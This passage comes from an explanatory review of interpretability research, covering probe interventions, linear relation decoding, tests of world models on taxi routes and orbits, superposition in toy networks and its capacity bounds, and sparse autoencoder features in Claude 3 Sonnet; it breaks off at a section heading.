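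An ordinary probe, fitted to minimise squared error on its data, predicted the years most accurately but failed this test. After the swap, the model's answers missed the target decade by about 3.7 decades (root-mean-square error), exactly as much as with no swap. A second probe, fitted by *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, predicted the years less accurately but reduced the error after the swap to about 2.7 decades. A direction fitted directly to make the swaps work reduced it to 2.5.

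Emneby and colleagues explain the failure with a formula. Choose axes along which the activations vary independently. The probe's weight on each axis is then

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the activations + *λ*/*n*),

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty and *n* the number of examples. The ordinary probe has *λ* = 0, so it divides by the variance alone, and an axis along which the activations barely move can get an enormous weight.

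An axis that the model uses might have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with birth year. The ordinary probe gives it a weight of 1/4. Another axis might be unrelated to birth year and have a variance of only 0.000001. With 8,000 examples, chance typically produces a covariance of about 0.000011, and dividing by the tiny variance gives a weight of about 11. Activations along this axis are so small that they change the probe's reading by only about 0.01. But the probe's direction in activation space points almost entirely along this axis, and swapping activations along it does nothing because everyone has nearly the same value there. The penalty that worked best in the experiment makes *λ*/*n* equal to 1.25. This reduces the useful weight only to 0.19, but the spurious one to about 0.00001.

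The standard check of testing probes on held-out data would have revealed the problem in Llama 2, where the ordinary probe did worse than the ridge probe on new names. The same check would have missed the problem in a second model, a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The ordinary probe's error on new sequences was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, but edits along the ordinary probe's directions had almost no effect.

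The result doesn't overturn Gurnee and Tegmark's probes. They used ridge regression with the penalty that predicted best, but Emneby and colleagues found that the best penalty for prediction can differ from the best one for intervention, and they recommend choosing the penalty by its effect under intervention. Very large penalties turn the probe towards the covariance, which describes how activations shift as the birth year rises. This is close to the "step" in the two-dimensional example at the start, so part of the ordinary probe's failure comes from using its weights where a step is needed. Interventions along even the best directions still missed by two and a half decades, and the language-model evidence comes from one attribute in one model.

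### From France to Paris

Facts like "the capital of France is Paris" relate two things, so neither a single direction nor a position on a scale describes them naturally. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear formula per relation could replace the model's computation. If **s** is the activation vector for "France" in a middle layer and **o** is the final vector from which the model predicts "Paris", they looked for a matrix *W* and a constant vector **b** with

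**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**

for every country. The matrix matters. Adding a constant vector, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", moves every country by the same step, whereas a matrix can pick out the part of the vector that carries the capital and discard the parts that carry the language or the currency. Adding a constant alone did much worse in their tests.

They computed *W* from the model itself by calculating how a small change in each number of **s** would change each number of **o** for each of eight example countries, then averaging the results. This slope was too shallow, so they multiplied it by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They then measured how often the formula predicted the same first token as the full model, on facts that the model gets right. For the editing test, they inverted the formula. To make the model say that Miles Davis played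 the guitar instead of the trumpet, they computed the change in **s** that should turn the vector for "trumpet" into the one for "guitar", applied it, and let the model continue.

| Relation in GPT-J | Formula agrees with model | Edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 93% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 84% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 78% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41% | 55% |

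The study covered 47 relations, and for almost half of them the formula agreed with the model more than 60% of the time. The clearest failure was the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods matched its answers more than 6% of the time, at any layer. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the model must retrieve these names in a more complicated way, perhaps over several layers. They noticed that the formula tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggested that there may be too many possible answers to encode linearly in one layer.

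For nearly all relations, edits succeeded more often than the formula's answers matched the model's. A partial explanation is that an edit depends on the difference between two answers, so the constant **b** cancels out and errors in it don't affect the edit. The researchers had also chosen the layer for each relation by how well edits worked there.

The formulas also recovered facts that the model encoded but did not output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J almost always repeated the falsehood and ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the capital formula to the activation vector for "England" in the same prompt, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

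### How often the two names occur together

In the survey of the number of possible answers, relations that look alike behaved differently. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, proposed that the deciding factor is how often the model has seen the two names together. They tested this in OLMo, a family of models whose developers published the training data in order. This let them count how often "France" and "Paris" had appeared in the same training sequence by any given point. They fitted the formulas of Hernandez and colleagues for about two dozen factual relations at eight points during training.

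The success rate of edits correlated more strongly with the average number of joint appearances (*r* = 0.82) than with the frequency of either name alone (0.66 and 0.59). In OLMo 7B, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times. This threshold was about 2,000 joint appearances for GPT-J and about 4,000 for OLMo 1B. Whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training made no difference.

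OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when given five examples, but edits to this relation succeeded only 44% of the time, which suggests that a model can know a relation well without representing it very linearly. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. This low frequency seems to explain the failed edits better than the number of possible answers does, since there are only 88 constellations. In the final model, though, accuracy and the success of edits usually went together, so frequency may make a fact both better known and more linear. Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with altered frequencies, which would show whether frequency is the cause.

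They did test the link in reverse, using the quality of the linear formulas to estimate how often a name occurs in the training data. An estimator fitted on OLMo came within a factor of ten for 65% of the answers in GPT-J, compared with 42% for an estimator that used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. The estimator fitted on OLMo still made some large errors, such as overestimating the frequency of the constellation Boötes by a factor of 346.

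Lee and colleagues list company to chief executive as a relation for which no representation has been found. Eight examples are few for estimating a large matrix, however, and *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes linear probes that do better with more data. These probes learn from 80% of the subjects in a relation and predict a vector for the answer, which the researchers compare with the vectors of every word in the vocabulary. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, so first place counts 1 and second place ½. It reached 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Each score averages several relations, so it doesn't show how well the probes do on chief executives. A relation on which the eight-example formula fails may therefore still be linearly readable, but the probes measure only whether the answer can be read,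 and no one has shown that the model reads it that way.

### A street map from taxi routes

Coordinates and capitals are static facts, but navigation also requires knowing how positions connect. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test where both the positions and their connections are known. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". A transformer learned to predict the next turn without receiving a map.

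They trained one model on each of three kinds of route: shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths (shortest after random changes to street lengths) and random walks. All three models did very well by the usual measures. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

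Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and a move is legal if its column isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different boards may differ in their legal moves only after a long series of moves. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some series of moves is legal from one but not the other.

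Their two tests therefore compare whole continuations:

- *Compression*: take two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination. Anything that can follow one can follow the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction*: take two routes that lead to different states. Some continuations are now legal after one route and illegal after the other, and the model should separate the two states in the same way. *Recall* is the share of these real differences that the model reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the model's differences that are real.

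The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

| Training routes | Intersection readable | Compression | Distinction: recall | Distinction: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The first two models may have failed partly because of their training. A model that has seen only efficient routes is unlikely to give a legal but roundabout turn a probability of even 1%, even if it has the right map. This doesn't explain the third model's failure, because its training routes wander everywhere. That model told different states apart almost perfectly, yet for half of the states it treated two ways of arriving at the same place as if they led to different places.

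This combination is possible because a probe measures the activation vector only along the directions of its weights. Two vectors can give the same reading and still differ in any direction perpendicular to those weights. Those differences can record how the route reached the intersection, and later computations can use them. A probe that is right 99% of the time shows that the vector contains the current intersection. A coherent world model also requires that, once the state is fixed, the rest of the route makes no difference to what can happen next, and probe accuracy does not test this.

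Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the routes. They kept the true intersections and added false streets only where the model's directions could not otherwise fit. The map from the random-walk model contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers across the blocks between. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors can't explain the impossible streets.

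To see whether this matters in practice, they forced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with other legal turns from which the destination was still reachable. When they replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, the share of routes the shortest-path model completed validly fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model handled detours much better. With 75% of its turns replaced, it completed 51% of routes when the replacements were the least likely turns and 74% when they were random. Its map was incoherent but good enough for most detours, which suggests that distinguishing different states matters more for this task than recognizing when different routes lead to the same state. Varied training data also helped in Othello, where the model trained on random games did well on both tests.

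Researchers can apply the same tests to language models that nobody trained for the task. In 2024 GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about the seating order of three people. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating orders, it usually gave different answers for each about which clues could follow, and it scored only 21% on compression.

### Orbits and Newton's law

The compression and distinction tests work only for a world with a finite number of states, which rules out most of physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues proposed a more widely applicable test, which they call an *inductive bias probe*. They give a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and observe how it extrapolates. Many answers fit a few data points, so the one the model gives reveals its assumptions.

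The main example is based on the history of science. Kepler described the paths of the planets, and Newton explained them by a force that also governs other motions. A model trained to predict orbits might learn only the paths, as Kepler did. If it has learned something equivalent to Newton's mechanics, it should need only a little further training to predict the forces on the planets. The model predicted orbits well but failed this test.

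On Othello and on a simpler task about moving along a lattice, the models' extrapolations tended to follow the set of legal next tokens. A model with this bias treats two boards as alike if they allow the same moves, even if their discs differ. That is enough for predicting the next move, but it works poorly for tasks that depend on the rest of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that models with a stronger bias towards the true state did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depend on that state.

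## Superposition in a small model, and how many features fit

The linear probes for Othello-GPT use 192 directions, and the model has 512 dimensions, so each board feature could have a direction perpendicular to all the others. A language model with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but ordinary text mentions far more people, places and topics than that. If each of them has its own direction, some directions must overlap, which causes interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a network small enough to show when training produces this overlap and what its drawbacks are.

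### A narrow layer and a ReLU

The network takes a list *x* of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list *h*, and tries to restore the original:

*h* = *W x*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W x* + *b*)

Column *i* of the matrix *W* is the direction of feature *i*, so *h* is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ gives one reading per feature, the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction. The network adds a constant, the *bias*, to each reading and then applies a *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over features and examples, where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

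Elhage and colleagues generated the inputs artificially. Each feature is zero with a probability called its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When sparsity is high, the inputs resemble language, where most tokens have nothing to do with any given topic, such as Martin Luther King.

"Toy Models of Superposition" first describes a small network given five features of decreasing importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon. Without the ReLU at its output, such a network never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are.

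### The pentagon by hand

Five directions of length 1 can be spaced 72° apart in a plane. The dot product is cos 72° = 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 for non-neighbours. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the two largest errors because they are negative. A bias of −0.31 would remove the other two but also reduce the true signal to 0.69.

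The network can compensate by making the directions longer. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 gets 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, its neighbours get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the others get negative values. The output is then exactly right for a value of 1, but a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 comes out as zero. A negative bias therefore reduces false signals but weakens true ones, and the trained pentagons had only a slight negative bias.

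Two active features cause worse errors:

| Active features (value 1) | Readings of features 1 to 5, length 1 | Output with longer directions and bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (non-neighbours) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, the network's output overstates both. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the output omits both and shows feature 2, which is absent. A better decoder could not fix this, because directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times direction 2, so the vector *h* is the same as if feature 2 alone were weakly active.

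### When features share space

Spreading the five directions differently would not reduce the total squared overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows that for *n* directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least *n*(*n* − *d*)/*d*, counting each pair twice. For five directions in two dimensions, the minimum is 7.5, which the pentagon reaches. But 87% of the pentagon's total comes from negative overlaps, which the ReLU removes when only one feature is active. Without a ReLU, negative overlaps cause as much error as positive ones, and the benefit of representing an extra feature never outweighs the interference.

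This advantage depends on features rarely being active at the same time. With five features at 90% sparsity, 33% of inputs have exactly one active feature and 8% have more than one. At 99% sparsity the figures are 4.8% and 0.1%, so inputs with one active feature are about 50 times as common as inputs with more than one.

The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows how importance enters. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability *p*. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance *I*, no greater than 1. The network has two sensible options:

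- It can store only the first feature and always report 0 for the second. The average loss is *pI*.
- It can store them in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. A positive *h* then means the first feature and a negative *h* the second. The network errs only when both are active and cancel, and the average loss is *p*²(1 + *I*).

Sharing is better when *p* < *I*/(1 + *I*). Two equally important features should share a dimension if each is active less than half the time, but if one is a tenth as important as the other, they should share only if each is active less than about 9% of the time. If the second feature is much more important than the first, it should have the dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues trained networks over a grid of sparsities and importances and found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them.

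Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. They divided the feature's squared length by the sum of every feature's squared overlap with its direction, including its own. For each feature in the pentagon, this gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at values such as 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/3 (triangles) and 3/4 (tetrahedra). They found this geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their toy model.

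Overlap also made the networks easier to attack. An adversary can distort an important feature's output by slightly changing the many features that overlap with it. Vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed.

### From two dimensions to thousands

In high-dimensional spaces, even randomly chosen directions usually overlap very little. The dot product of two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√*d*, which is 1/64 for *d* = 4,096. If *k* features are active with value 1, each adds an error of about 1/64 to the reading of any other feature. These errors have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √*k*/64.

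Suppose a model stores a million features in random directions and counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. Treating the errors as normally distributed gives the following numbers of false alarms:

| Active features | Typical error | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | none |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.2 on average |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 690 |
| 400 | 0.31 | about 55,000 |

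The number of features active at once limits the model far more than the number it stores. With 100 active features, false alarms outnumber true detections by almost seven to one. With 16 active, the model could store a billion features and would still probably produce no false alarms.

### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng proved a precise version of this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They consider *m* features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most *k* are non-zero at once. They store the features as a sum of directions, as in the toy model, and call them linearly readable if each has a probe whose reading is within ε of the feature's true value for every permitted combination of features.

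If the decoder can be non-linear, linear storage needs few dimensions. Results on *compressed sensing* from the 2000s show that on the order of

*k* log(*m*/*k*)

dimensions are enough to recover all the values exactly. The decoder considers every list of values that would produce the observed vector and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which requires solving an optimisation problem for each input.

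Linear reading is more expensive. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that a number of dimensions on the order of

*k*² log *m* / ε²

is enough, and that for a fixed ε any solution needs at least on the order of

(*k*² / log *k*) · log(*m*/*k*).

The second bound assumes that ε is larger than √5 · *k*^(3/2)/√*m*, which is about 0.14 for a million features with 16 active. Both bounds leave out constant factors. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, while squaring the number of stored features about doubles them. With *k* fixed, the number of linearly readable features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

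The first bound has a short proof. Suppose any two feature directions overlap by less than ε/*k*, and the same directions serve as probes. At most *k* active features can then disturb a reading, each by less than ε/*k*, so the total error stays below ε. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability once there are on the order of *k*² log *m*/ε² dimensions.

Crowded feature directions are harmless if the probes are chosen well, so the second bound doesn't follow from the fact that too many directions in a small space must crowd together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng construct a case in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel, all the probes are nearly parallel to one another, and each probe is almost perpendicular to its own feature's direction. Every feature is still readable because, as with the French and plural steps, each probe is nearly perpendicular to the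 directions of the *other* features. If all the directions and probes must have length 1, this geometry is impossible, and each probe has to point almost along its own feature's direction.

The actual proof puts the dot product of every probe with every feature direction into a table with *m* rows and *m* columns. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature. The rank of the table, which is the number of independent rows it has, can't exceed the number of dimensions. The proof then takes four steps:

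1. A result by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that a table of low rank with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry elsewhere. If there are too few dimensions, any group of about *m*/(4*k*) features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/*k*.
2. Draw a line between every two features that interfere. Turán's theorem, a classic result about networks of points and lines, implies that there must be a great many lines.
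3. Some probe must therefore pick up interference from at least 2*k* features, and at least *k* of these disturb it in the same direction.
4. Activating those *k* features together gives an error larger than ε, so the probes don't meet the requirement.

For yes-or-no features, the same lower bound holds if the decoder adds a bias and a ReLU to each linear reading. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't separate present from absent features if their linear readings already overlap. This is consistent with the toy model, in which the ReLU made superposition possible. When only one of two opposite features is active, the linear reading is 1 for the active feature and −1 for the absent one. A threshold can already separate these, and the ReLU only changes the −1 to 0. When both are active, both readings are 0 and the ReLU doesn't help.

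### Worst cases and typical cases

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng require the probes to work for *every* combination of *k* features. For a million features, 16 of them active, their proof guarantees an error below 0.5 with about 66,000 dimensions, allowing at most a 1% chance of drawing unsuitable directions. The estimate for random directions, however, suggested that 4,096 dimensions would be ample.

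The two calculations differ because a few combinations of features are much worse than the rest. For any probe in the 4,096-dimensional example, consider the 16 features, out of the million, that overlap with it most. Each overlaps by about 0.07 instead of the typical 0.016, and all 16 errors have the same sign, so together they produce a reading of about 1.1 for a feature that is absent. A random text is very unlikely to contain exactly these 16 features.

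Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a bound for the typical case. He fixes one combination of *k* features before drawing the directions at random. Without other noise, all readings are then within ε of the truth with a failure probability of at most δ if the number of dimensions is at least

(2*k*/ε²) · ln(2*m*/δ).

In the example, with δ = 1%, this comes to about 2,400. The requirement grows with *k* instead of *k*² because the random errors partly cancel. In Vompa's simulations with random directions, a normal approximation predicted rare failures well.

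Vompa's bound is probably closer to what a model needs on most inputs, but it assumes random directions chosen independently of which features occur together. Training can make the directions of co-occurring features more or less similar than random ones would be. The worst-case bound is more relevant when searching for inputs that make a probe fail, as Balogh and Jelasity did with their chess models.

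Vompa also points out that transformers can run iterative non-linear decoders, so they could in principle pack features more densely than any linear probe can read, though this doesn't show that they do.

### Features that occur together

In real text, "Christmas" often appears near "December", so the two features are active together more often than by chance. Elhage and colleagues tested artificial features that always occur together. Their networks tended to place such features at right angles, or side by side if there was no room.

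Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the artificial data with real word statistics. They divided Wikipedia text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. This gave them 10,000 yes-or-no features with realistic correlations, which they trained the same kind of ReLU network to compress and reconstruct.

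They found that interference can improve a reading. The network's output for word *i* is

ReLU(|**w**ᵢ|² *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other words. As an invented example, let "Beatles" have a squared length of 0.5, an overlap of 0.2 with each of three band members' surnames, and a bias of −0.5. On its own it reads 0. With all three surnames it reads 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.6. If the surnames appear without "Beatles", the reading is 0.1, because the bias cancels most of their contribution.

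The trained network behaved similarly. It barely detected "Beatles" when given the word alone, but on real text its reading accounted for more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. Context improved the reading in 81% of the chunks that contained "Beatles". Such a network can restore familiar combinations of words using little capacity, but it will do badly on unusual ones. Its reading for "Beatles" also partly measures the surrounding words.

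Related words formed clusters, such as verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added *weight decay*, a standard penalty on large weights. Storing each word separately and filtering out the interference requires directions of about length 1, so their total squared length is close to the number of words. Using the correlations between words requires a total squared length of only about the number of dimensions. Weight decay therefore favours using the correlations.

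The learned directions for the months formed a circle, reflecting the data, in which January occurs more often with December and February than with August. No two of these directions were at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered the months with an *R*² of 0.98. "December" contributed to the reading of "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled out. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were linearly readable by the researchers' criterion, while another 4,073 could only be recovered non-linearly.

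Clusters and circles in language models, which a later section describes, could therefore come from word statistics alone. They can also arise because a model computes with a quantity. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one American city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities, but a linear probe still recovered the map, with an *R*² of 0.98 on cities it had not seen. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. The network therefore uses its map, whereas nobody has shown that Llama 2 uses its place coordinates. However, the network's task was designed to require coordinates, so we can infer little from this result about models trained on ordinary text.

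### Evidence in language models

Superposition became popular as an explanation for why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites an image-model neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

The reverse doesn't follow. Shi and colleagues describe two other ways to get such neurons:

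- Two features can have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. If they are at 45° to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, though nothing overlaps and a rotation would separate them completely.
- Random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and training can leave them there even when every feature could have had its own. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in small models in 2024.

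Stronger evidence would be a count showing more features than dimensions, and a decoder that recovers every feature. The output layer of a language model nearly meets this standard by design, because it has a vector for each of tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts represented in the middle layers. Sparse autoencoders (covered in a later section) find more directions than dimensions there, but researchers choose the number of directions in advance. The capacity theorems also assume one direction per feature, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape. The theorems show that superposition in the middle layers is possible, and it is plausible, but nobody knows how many features those layers contain.

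Superposition might also partly explain why a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, as Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1 divided by the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions should halve the error if interference dominates it. Shi and colleagues report that the loss of open language models fell with width to the power of −0.91, close to the predicted −1. This comparison treats tokens as the features and uses the output layer, where superposition is least in doubt. Other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent, so the result does not show that interference causes the loss.

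### Computing in superposition

A layer also has to calculate new features from the ones it receives. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input. The obvious method needs two neurons per input, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). When inputs were sparse, however, the network used the same neurons for several inputs. Some neurons inhibited outputs that others had wrongly excited, and the final ReLU set any negative results to zero.

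Theory suggests that a network can compute far fewer features than it can store. In 2024 Adler and Shavit considered networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of *N* features of the form "A and B". Specifying the list takes on the order of *N* log *N* bits. A network with a fixed number of layers, each *w* neurons wide, has on the order of *w*² weights to hold that information, so *N* can be at most about *w*²/log *w*. This grows slightly slower than the square of the width, whereas the number of stored features can grow exponentially with width. A network that only has to compute one particular list may be smaller.

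In the same year, Hänni and colleagues gave a construction for one such list, all possible pairs. Each neuron connects to a random set of inputs and has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two of its inputs are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both A and B gives the value of "A and B". The required width grows only with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. But for a million inputs that power alone is about 25 billion, so the formula gives no useful estimate for real models.

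These constructions don't show that training finds such solutions, and one apparent example led to a dispute that Shi and colleagues trace through three papers. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. It did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. In 2026 Bhagat and colleagues found that the set-up had unintentionally mixed the inputs into the target and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing, though their curves came from single runs.

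Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the clean task. With the usual squared error, it handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which gives more weight to large errors, such as those from ignoring an input, it handled them all. Each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 inputs. To check this, they moved one input's activity pattern onto another input's neurons, and the strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, at least in this small network, but whether it does depends on the loss. Language models train on a different loss and a far more complicated task.

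Overlap also makes a model's weights harder to interpret, since a connection between two features may be useful or may only be a side effect of the overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call this a central problem for explaining a model's circuits in general, not just its behaviour on a single example.

Probes can mislead in a similar way. Hänni and colleagues showed that a linear readout can recover every feature of the form "A and B" from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. A probe that finds such a feature in a trained model may therefore have found something that a random layer that wide would also provide.

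## Claude 3 Sonnet: splitting activations into millions of features

A linear probe can find a feature only if someone has thought of it and labelled examples. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a long list of directions from unlabelled activation vectors, and researchers then work out what each direction responds to. Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized model, showed that the method works on a large commercial model.

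### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of the network, the *encoder*, takes an activation vector *h* and computes a value for every feature:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

The second half, the *decoder*, multiplies each feature's direction **d**ᵢ by its value and adds up the results to rebuild the vector:

*ĥ* = **c** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

Researchers call the list of directions a *dictionary*. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder's weights and the constants to minimise the average of

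|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ |**d**ᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, which pushes most of the values to zero, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

The four words from the start of this report can serve as a small example. Suppose the dictionary contains a French direction, (2, 1), and a plural direction, (1, 2). The encoder computes ReLU((2*h*₁ − *h*₂)/3) for French and ReLU((2*h*₂ − *h*₁)/3) for plural.

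| Word | Activation vector | French | Plural | Reconstruction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| cats | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | (1, 2) | 2.24*λ* |
| chat | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) | 2.24*λ* |
| chats | (3, 3) | 1 | 1 | (3, 3) | 4.47*λ* |

The reconstruction is perfect, but these values don't minimise the loss. For "cats", lowering the plural value from 1 to 1 − 0.22*λ* reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Autoencoders of this kind therefore underestimate feature values, a problem known as *shrinkage*. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* largest values.

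The autoencoder's design assumes most of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation vector is treated as a sum of directions, where each feature has one direction and a strength that can't be negative, and only a few features can be active at once. The encoder must also detect each feature with a weighted sum and a threshold, although features in superposition can be packed so tightly that only a more complicated method can recover them. An autoencoder will return a list of directions whether or not the model stores its features this way, so the list itself isn't evidence for the hypothesis. To test it, we have to look at how well the sums match the activations and what the directions do.

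### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that were.

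One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this interpretation, the researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the bridge is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on mentions of other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The feature also responded to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

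These ratings test whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure the reverse, whether the feature is active whenever the bridge is present, and checked this only informally.

They then held the feature at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the direction can push the output towards the bridge when it is set far above its normal range.

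Another feature was active on errors in code, such as a misspelt variable name or a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers amplified it, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

Switching features off is a better test of whether the model normally uses them, because it doesn't require setting them to exaggerated values. The researchers gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, ending in "John feels", and set each active feature to zero in turn. The two features that contributed most to the answer "sad" over "happy" were for wanting to be alone and for sadness, so the model does use at least some of these features.

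### Missing, split and absorbed features

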